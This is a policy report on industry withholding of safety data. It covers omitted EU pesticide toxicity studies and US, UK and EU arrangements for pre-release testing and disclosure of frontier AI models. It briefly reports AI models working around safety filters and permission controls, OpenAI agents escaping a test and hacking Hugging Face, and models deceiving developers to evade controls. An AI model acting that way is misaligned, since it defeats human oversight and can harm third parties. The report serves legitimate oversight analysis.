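| Abamectin | Syngenta | 2005, repeated 2007 | Austria asked for the study | Stricter safety limits |
| Ethoprophos | Bayer | 2004 | EFSA noticed the gap | Contributed to loss of approval |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta | 2003 | Germany learned of it around 2017 | Contributed to a hazard classification |
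| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha | 2005 | EFSA or a member state found it | Possible |
| Fenamidone | Bayer | 2005 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Possible |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta | 2001 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Possible |
| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical | 2007 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Possible |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer | 2004 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | None |
| Buprofezin | Unknown | About 2002 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA | Unknown |

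The 26% shortfall is much smaller than the roughly 90% of nanomaterials missing from the EPA's voluntary programme, but the two figures measure different things. The pesticide comparison could not detect studies that companies withheld from both the EPA and the EU, so the true share may be higher. It also covered only one kind of test, and the share could differ for tests that every pesticide must undergo.

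In one of the nine cases, EU authorities had already assessed the study, Bayer's test of ethoprophos, in 2005. They reported no effects on behaviour, while an evaluation for the EPA that year found such effects at every dose. When another company, AMVAC, applied in 2016 to renew the approval, its dossier contained seven other studies of reproduction and development from the original application, but not this one or the evaluation for the EPA.

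### Effects on safety limits

To set a safe limit on how much of a pesticide people can consume, regulators usually divide the highest dose that did no harm in animals by a safety factor, often 100. The limit can therefore be too high if a study that found harm at a lower dose is missing.

The EU had based its limit for a single day's intake of fluazinam, a fungicide, on a harmless dose of 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rabbits. In the missing study, the harmless dose for young rats was 2 milligrams per kilogram. With a safety factor of 100, the limit would fall by about 70%, from 0.07 to 0.02 milligrams per kilogram. The same calculation would cut the limit for pyridaben by more than half. EU authorities had not decided on either change when Mie and Rudén published their paper.

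The withheld study of abamectin found delayed sexual development in young rats, and the EU based new, lower exposure limits on that result when it renewed the pesticide's approval in March 2023. Some earlier uses, such as spraying apples, could expose people to more than the new limits allow, so regulators planned to restrict or end them.

The delay can affect people who never handle a pesticide. Apple growers in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, use fluazinam heavily. A survey of 24 sites near orchards, including children's playgrounds, found fluazinam on the grass at seven sites in spring and twelve in summer. Italian authorities did not have the 2005 study, so they could not use it to judge whether these residues were safe for children.

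### The companies' reasons and the authorities' response

Mie and Rudén could not establish why the companies left the studies out. One possible explanation is that the renewal applicant did not know about a study another company had run. Syngenta, for example, was not among the five companies that applied to renew abamectin in 2016. But it had not submitted its studies for the original approval in 2008 either, or when it sought a change to the conditions of approval in 2013. With pymetrozine, Syngenta both sponsored the missing study and applied for the renewal.

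Bayer and Syngenta had told the European Commission in 2016 that they operated with "the highest standards of stewardship, safety and proper practice".

Once authorities knew about the missing studies, they generally asked for them or added them to their reviews. Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which an EU country had punished a company for withholding a study. Four of the nine pesticides were on sale in Sweden when the laboratories reported their results, and none of the companies that sponsored those studies had told the Swedish regulator about them.

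### Notice before a study begins

Since March 2021, EU law has required companies to notify EFSA of a new pesticide toxicity study by the time it starts. As with a register of drug trials, officials learn of the study before anyone knows its result. When the company later applies for approval, officials can compare its dossier with the notified studies and ask about any that are missing.

Mie and Rudén expect that if authorities enforce the rule strictly, it will stop companies from withholding new studies. They base this on how the rule works and don't report how many studies companies have notified or how many gaps officials have found.

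The rule will take a long time to affect most decisions because it does not cover studies that began before March 2021, and companies generally reuse their old studies when they renew an approval. Of the 318 approved substances that Mie and Rudén counted, the EU had approved only four for the first time in the previous five years.

They suggest finding older studies through the records of testing laboratories. Government inspectors already check that laboratories follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for documenting studies, and can obtain lists of the studies each laboratory has run. Officials could compare these lists with the dossiers. This would also reveal studies that companies had never sent to any regulator.

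Neither method prevents a company from designing a study so that it is less likely to find harm. Earlier tests of fenamidone had suggested effects on the brain in one strain of rat, so the EPA asked Bayer to use that strain in its developmental study. Bayer used a different strain, and the EPA asked it to repeat part of the work. Mie and Rudén want regulators to commission the studies themselves and charge the companies for them.

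### Vague wording, low odds of detection and small penalties

Vague wording probably explains more of the American failures than the European ones. Section 8(e) asks companies to judge what counts as a substantial risk, and DuPont defended itself by citing a difference of interpretation. The problem remains. In the EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, the manufacturer 3M complains that the guidance is ambiguous and some of its tests for reporting contamination are subjective. Companies have an interest in making this complaint, but the agency agreed that the guidance needed updating and planned to publish a draft in 2026.

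EU law required companies to report every study, including those that found no harm, but about a quarter of the studies in the comparison were still missing, so clearer wording would not be enough.

Low odds of detection are a better explanation there. EU authorities had no list of the studies that companies had run, and learned of five of the nine omissions from two university researchers. The authorities could have made some of the same comparisons earlier, because one of the American collections had been public since 2009. In the United States, the EPA had to rely on companies to search their own files. Representatives of both the EPA and Congress had recognised the danger by 1976, when a congressional staff report recommended systematic monitoring of pesticide companies and laboratories, and swift penalties.

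Penalties also have to be large compared with what a company gains by withholding a study. Suppose disclosing evidence of harm would cost a company $50 million in profits, and the company expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught if it hides the evidence. With a penalty the size of DuPont's, its expected fine is about $1 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, the fine would be much less than the cost of disclosing.

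In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million for failing to give the FDA safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia. With a one-in-ten chance of a fine that size, the company in the example would still pay only $24 million on average. If the chance were one in four, it would pay $61 million on average, and disclosing would be cheaper. These figures leave out lawsuits and reputational damage, which can cost more than the fine.

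Mie and Rudén found that, for pesticide studies begun before 2021, the only apparent consequence for a company caught withholding a study in the EU was having to submit it. National laws might allow penalties, but without penalties, better detection would get more studies to regulators while giving companies little reason to volunteer them.

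## Unreleased AI models: voluntary testing by the US and British governments

Since 2024, leading American AI developers have let government evaluators test some of their models before release. These evaluators run their own tests, whereas the chemical and drug regulators in the earlier cases relied mostly on companies' studies. A developer cannot hide a bad result that the evaluators find, but it still chooses which models and versions to give them. In 2026 the US government also began to influence when developers released their models, and for a time it asked them not to share new ones with British testers.

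The American evaluator is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023.

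### What a developer can share before release

In its basic form, pre-deployment access lets the evaluator set the model tasks and record what it does. The results depend heavily on which version is tested, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, for approved users, has looser filters. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on known flaws in an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and the model wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5.1 would probably have seen far fewer working attacks, because its filters are meant to stop such work.

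An evaluator needs to test a model without safeguards, to measure what the model could do for someone who got around them, and with safeguards, to measure how hard they are to get around.

A test's usefulness also depends on how close the tested version is to the one users will get. AISI tested two versions of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on a simulated 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. The earlier version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. But the later version, which Anthropic gave its partners, also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that the earlier one had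 never solved.

The developer's own records are most useful for rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's internal use of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Even if the rate were exactly 0.01%, an evaluator that collected 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no cases. The developer's test scores are harder to use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic had reported for the previous models, partly because those results depended on the company's internal testing tools.

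A developer can also explain how it trained the model and how the safeguards work. An evaluator that knows what was in the training data can check whether it included the test questions. One that knows how a filter works can look for requests the filter would miss.

The table compares these kinds of data with what the US government has said about its agreements in NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

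| What a developer can share | What an evaluator can learn from it | What NIST has said |
|---|---|---|
| The model, before release | How it performs on the evaluator's own tests | The agreements provide for this |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What it could do for someone who got around them | Developers "frequently" supply one |
| The developer's own test results and monitoring | Rare behaviour, and tests the evaluator has not run | The agreements support "information-sharing", with no details |
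| How the developer trained and safeguarded the model | Where the tests or the safeguards may fail | The same |

Developers frequently supply versions without safeguards, but as far as the public knows, they can refuse. The Indian Express reports that voluntary agreements give Britain's AISI access to models before deployment. AISI has also received versions without some safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute's tests of three OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Neither government has announced a list of internal results that a developer must hand over.

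### Five developers and more than 40 evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements on voluntary testing with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Jackson reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) that these were memorandums of understanding with no legal force. A company could therefore withhold a model without breaching a contract. The agreements gave the institute access to models before and after release so it could assess their abilities and look for ways to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the developers.

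On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five. It had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and some tests may take place in classified facilities.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is evidence of real access, because an evaluator cannot get an unreleased model without the developer's help. But it does not show how complete the access was, because NIST did not say how many models CAISI had tested or how many it could have tested. If the five developers had produced 60 models worth testing, for example, 40 evaluations could have covered two-thirds of them at one evaluation per model, or only a sixth if CAISI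 had evaluated each model four times for different dangers.

The industry also includes companies other than the five signatories. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, lists Meta and Nvidia among the American companies developing frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable available. It also names the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

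### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The administration responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the text of which is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

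1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

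The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave access for two days would still fit the description. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not be covered. The order includes no request for developers' own test results or for versions without safeguards, though officials could have added such terms to the framework.

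The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing an AI model, but that limit applies only to the framework. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Export controls on Anthropic and a delay for OpenAI

On 12 June the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing immediate national security concerns. According to Simula, the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut down both models for all users. In a House of Lords debate four days later, a peer said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The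 models returned on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

A British minister said in the same debate that AISI had received both models before release and used them to identify risks. Anthropic had therefore taken part in voluntary testing abroad but still had to withdraw its products at home.

OpenAI launched next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had previewed the models' capabilities to officials and was limiting the release at their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

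Export controls let the government stop a product from reaching users, unlike a backstop power, which a firm can avoid by supplying the missing data. Officials have not published what they want to see before a release, so a developer cannot know how much disclosure would be enough to avoid export controls.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

The administration finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss it with industry on 4 August, but that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day's meeting. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

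The White House then kept the framework confidential. According to Homeland Security News Wire's critical commentary *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria evaluators use, who the trusted partners are, or how the government reaches its conclusions. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out developers of open-source models. Developers who were not at the meeting would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

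In September, organisations on the left and right jointly asked for the framework's release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in November the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

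There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Detailed test results could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire accepts the first reason but argues it does not justify hiding basic definitions and criteria. That argument is persuasive because drug regulators publish the kinds of trial they require without revealing how to make the drug.

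Secrecy also weakens the pressure that drives unravelling. If nobody outside government knows which developers took part, customers and investors cannot think worse of those that did not, or distinguish a model that passed its tests from one that nobody tested. The government can still draw conclusions about a developer that stays away, but only if it knows that the developer has a model worth testing.

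### An evaluator without a director or publications

While officials were preparing the framework, they also restricted CAISI, the existing evaluator. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June, citing unnamed people, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the order took effect. White House officials also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to test models and share its findings within government.

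CAISI had also been losing leaders. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting, and the replacement left after a few months. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and that it had not resumed publishing its research.

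Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had changed a finding.

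OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that the company saw some benefit in having a competent tester. This does not prove that OpenAI wanted stricter testing, because a developer might prefer a familiar civilian evaluator to security agencies that could delay a launch.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to adopt:

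- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for example for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- An internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

An auditor could learn much more than a government tester with a few weeks' access, because it could examine the developer's records as well as the model. But according to the law firm's description of the Accord, the audit reports go to the board, not the government. The companies could therefore keep every promise in the Accord without giving a government evaluator any data.

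The president called the approach "self-policing". The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which gives them some of the functions of a trade body. The nuclear industry's own body gives the regulator equipment data, but the Accord has no similar arrangement. The Accord supports turning its commitments into law, but only "over time". Ten days after the signing, a presidential task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

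### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. It says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Other developers could see from the export controls against Anthropic what could happen if they refused a request, and OpenAI limited its launch two weeks later. The Center opposes the administration on broader grounds and warns of favouritism, but it says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

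Other evidence suggests that developers cooperate willingly. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to testing under President Biden, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so before either the executive order or the export controls. Early access can also benefit developers, since government experts may find a flaw before customers or criminals do. The executive order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

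The two readings fit different stages of the process. Signing a testing agreement seems to have been voluntary. The timing of a major release was less so after 12 June, because developers had seen the government withdraw a competitor's models and could not rule out the same treatment. A developer releasing a very capable model without joining the framework would help show how voluntary participation was, but because the list of participants is secret, outsiders might not notice if this had happened.

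How completely developers disclose safety data depends less on what the system is called than on what they have to submit. An applicant for a drug licence knows what the file must contain. A developer facing unpublished criteria has a reason to keep officials satisfied, but may be able to do so without handing over everything it knows.

The June intervention could have made disclosure less attractive. Anthropic had drawn attention to Mythos's hacking ability two months before the export controls, though the public does not know whether the company's own findings led to them. If other developers believe that reporting frank results can get a product shut down, they have more to lose by sharing them. Stopping a dangerous release may still be right, but a promise of confidentiality will not remove this deterrent.

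### What outsiders know about the American tests

The May announcement included some facts about participation. Since then, information has come mainly from company statements and news reports. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

No public record shows whether a developer gave CAISI its strongest version, supplied one without safeguards, or passed on worrying results from its own tests. A developer could announce that government experts had tested its model without saying that they had seen only an earlier version or had run out of time. Readers would need CAISI's report to learn of such limits.

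Congress could obtain some of this information without making it public. In August it began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing, and several senators wrote to the administration about the framework. When evaluations are confidential, the public has to trust the same officials who decide whether to delay a release. Confidentiality does not by itself mean that data are missing, but those officials may not have all the data.

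### AISI's access before September 2026

AISI has more money than its American counterpart but depends even more on goodwill, because the leading developers are mostly American. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Clark, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI therefore had to rely on agreements and personal relationships with the companies.

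AISI has often received valuable access to unreleased models. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In April 2026 it tested Mythos and found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had assessed before. It also estimated that such abilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. The government then sent British companies a warning, *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. Companies could use that information to strengthen their defences before more people had access to similar models.

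Access had been inconsistent, though. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not given the institute their latest models before release. In 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had shared with the institute only after release. An evaluator who gets access after release can still warn the public, but cannot persuade the developer to fix a problem before anyone uses the model.

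### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations got access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The institute later said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

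AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1 once it was public, since it has the same underlying model. But Fable's filters would have blocked much of the work AISI most needed to measure.

It is unclear why Anthropic withheld the model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that it did so after a request from Washington. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The exclusion of every foreign organisation is consistent with either a government request or Anthropic's own caution, less than three months after export controls had forced it to shut down two models.

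AISI had also recently published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the previous version, Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. But an evaluator that relies on voluntary access could become more cautious about publishing embarrassing results, because it has to ask the same company for its next model.

Commentators disagreed about how serious the decision was. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called it a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days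 earlier. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models at cyberattacks, so its absence mattered more than most models' would have, though it did not mean that the whole arrangement had collapsed.

### Washington's request and its reversal

The problem appeared to spread later that month, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The White House had asked them to hold the models back until it had completed its own review. Bloomberg called this an instruction, while other reports called it a request. After the events of June, the companies may not have seen much difference between the two.

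This participation gap differs from those in the earlier cases. Nanomaterial companies stayed out of the EPA's programme for their own reasons, whereas an AI developer might have been willing to share its model with Britain but had a reason not to offend the government that could restrict its sales. AISI could not solve that problem by offering confidentiality or faster tests. Oxford researchers had warned in July that Britain could not count on access to the most advanced models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*.

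The United States then changed its position. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said that a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring it about.

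AISI regained access through diplomacy, which did not give it a right to that access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What outsiders know about the British tests

Britain publishes more than the United States now does. On 1 December AISI released results for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke through it. AISI stated that it had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public products. It did not say whether it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

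AISI can usually tell when a developer has released a model without offering it for testing, because releases are easy to notice. It has no comparable way to find out about models that companies use only internally, or about stronger versions of the models it receives. CAISI's tests of unreleased models show that such systems exist.

The public has less information than AISI does, and learned of the Mythos 5.1 decision from a newspaper. Narayan did not name all the models under evaluation in October, and ministers have never confirmed whether AISI lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1. AISI's published results cover only the models it tested, not those it asked for and did not get.

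Parliament has had trouble getting information too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that the committee had waited almost two months for confirmation of its request to meet the institute. The delay may have been administrative, but it slowed an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, had raised a more serious failure three days earlier in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In July, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident the government was in developers' tests before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering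 legal requirements.

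## Laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information. Developers must mostly hand over policies, summaries and incident reports that they write themselves. Only the EU can demand a model for testing, and it does not routinely test models before release. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most duties under Illinois's law begin in 2028, so there is little evidence yet of how well developers comply.

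### Who has to disclose what

The state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" at a tenth of that amount of computation, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the 10^26 threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

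California's disclosure law is SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53's wording, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit requirement.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
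|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, most duties 2028 |
| What developers publish | Summary of training data | Safety framework; summary of risk tests by the day of release | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| What they give officials | Notice that a model qualifies; test results and other documents on request | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Audit report and disclosure statement |
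| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | The Commission can demand documents and test the model | None required | A state office reviews frameworks | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

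All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the general duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to send a safety report on each new model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI unit, normally by the time of release. They also agree to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still requires developers that don't sign to disclose safety information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any of the state laws.

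### Safety policies, incident reports and test results

California requires each large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow the framework and can be fined for breaking it. The framework describes what the company plans to do, so a regulator can't learn from it how a particular model behaved.

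The law requires a large developer to publish a report before or on the day it releases a model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results and how far outsiders took part. If a developer runs twelve tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its framework calls for only five of them, it has to summarise only those five. The law lets it leave out the other seven, unless doing so makes its public statements about catastrophic risk materially misleading, which the law forbids.

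For a model it uses only internally, a developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks instead of publishing a report. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, the state has to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

California and New York require AI developers to report only a few kinds of incident. Developers must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), tampering with those weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone is hurt. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The only near miss they must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this,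 in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody was reported hurt, so the company would have had to tell California only if the agents' conduct met that last description. The federal order on automated vehicles similarly covers crashes but not near misses.

### Which governments can get the model

None of these disclosure laws requires developers to give an American state a model to test before release. But California's law does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as a release, so a developer can give an unreleased model to a government evaluator without having to publish its report early.

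The EU has more power. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents, including its test results. Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself and request access to the source code if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can fine a developer that refuses access or gives an incomplete answer. But the Act does not reserve time for officials to test a model before its release. Governments that want to do so still usually rely on voluntary access of the kind that the American and British evaluators negotiate.

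### How officials could find an omission

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of SB 53 supports this claim. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They have to explain each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law does not provide for routine inspection of it.

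That leaves employees as the most likely source. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a missing test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to CSIS, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

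New York will have more staff to review the documents. Its new office, DIGIT, will review frameworks with help from a state research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate AI systems independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026)). The state will therefore have a list of developers, which the EPA lacked for nanomaterials, but not a list of the tests each developer has run.

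An auditor could get closer to such a list. The Illinois law requires auditors to be independent and have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and they assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. Two National Law Review articles differ on what the state will receive. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says developers submit a summary and a redacted report, while *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says officials receive the full report. If the first account is right, a developer could remove the passages that would help officials most.

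The fines are another weakness. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum is $300 million and California's is $1 million per violation. As with withheld chemical studies, California's fine could be far smaller than what a developer would lose by disclosing a bad result. Bad publicity or the loss of a government contract might be a stronger deterrent. California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law's penalty section applies only to large ones.

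### Early evidence on compliance

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades developers' safety practices. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

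The timing suggests that the laws had an effect. OpenAI released a new governance framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and according to Mondaq the company had written it to match the three states' requirements. But models also became much more dangerous over the same period, and developers might have expanded their policies anyway. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

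A policy is hard to enforce when the company it governs wrote it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classified as a high cybersecurity risk. Controlplane Labs' *They asked for regulation*, an anonymous blog post, presents the release as the first breach of a framework under SB 53. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

A week later Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to carry out new risk evaluations after a "material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when Model Republic asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. SB 53 lets each large developer define in its framework when a model has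 changed enough to need a new report, which gives Google's answer some support. Model Republic adds that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

Outsiders know even less about incident reports. California was slow to set up its reporting system. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the Office of Emergency Services was still giving developers only contact details after the duty to report had begun. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office does not have to publish its first summary until January 2027. That summary will pool the reports anonymously, so it may not show which developers have never reported anything. New York's first summary is due a year later.

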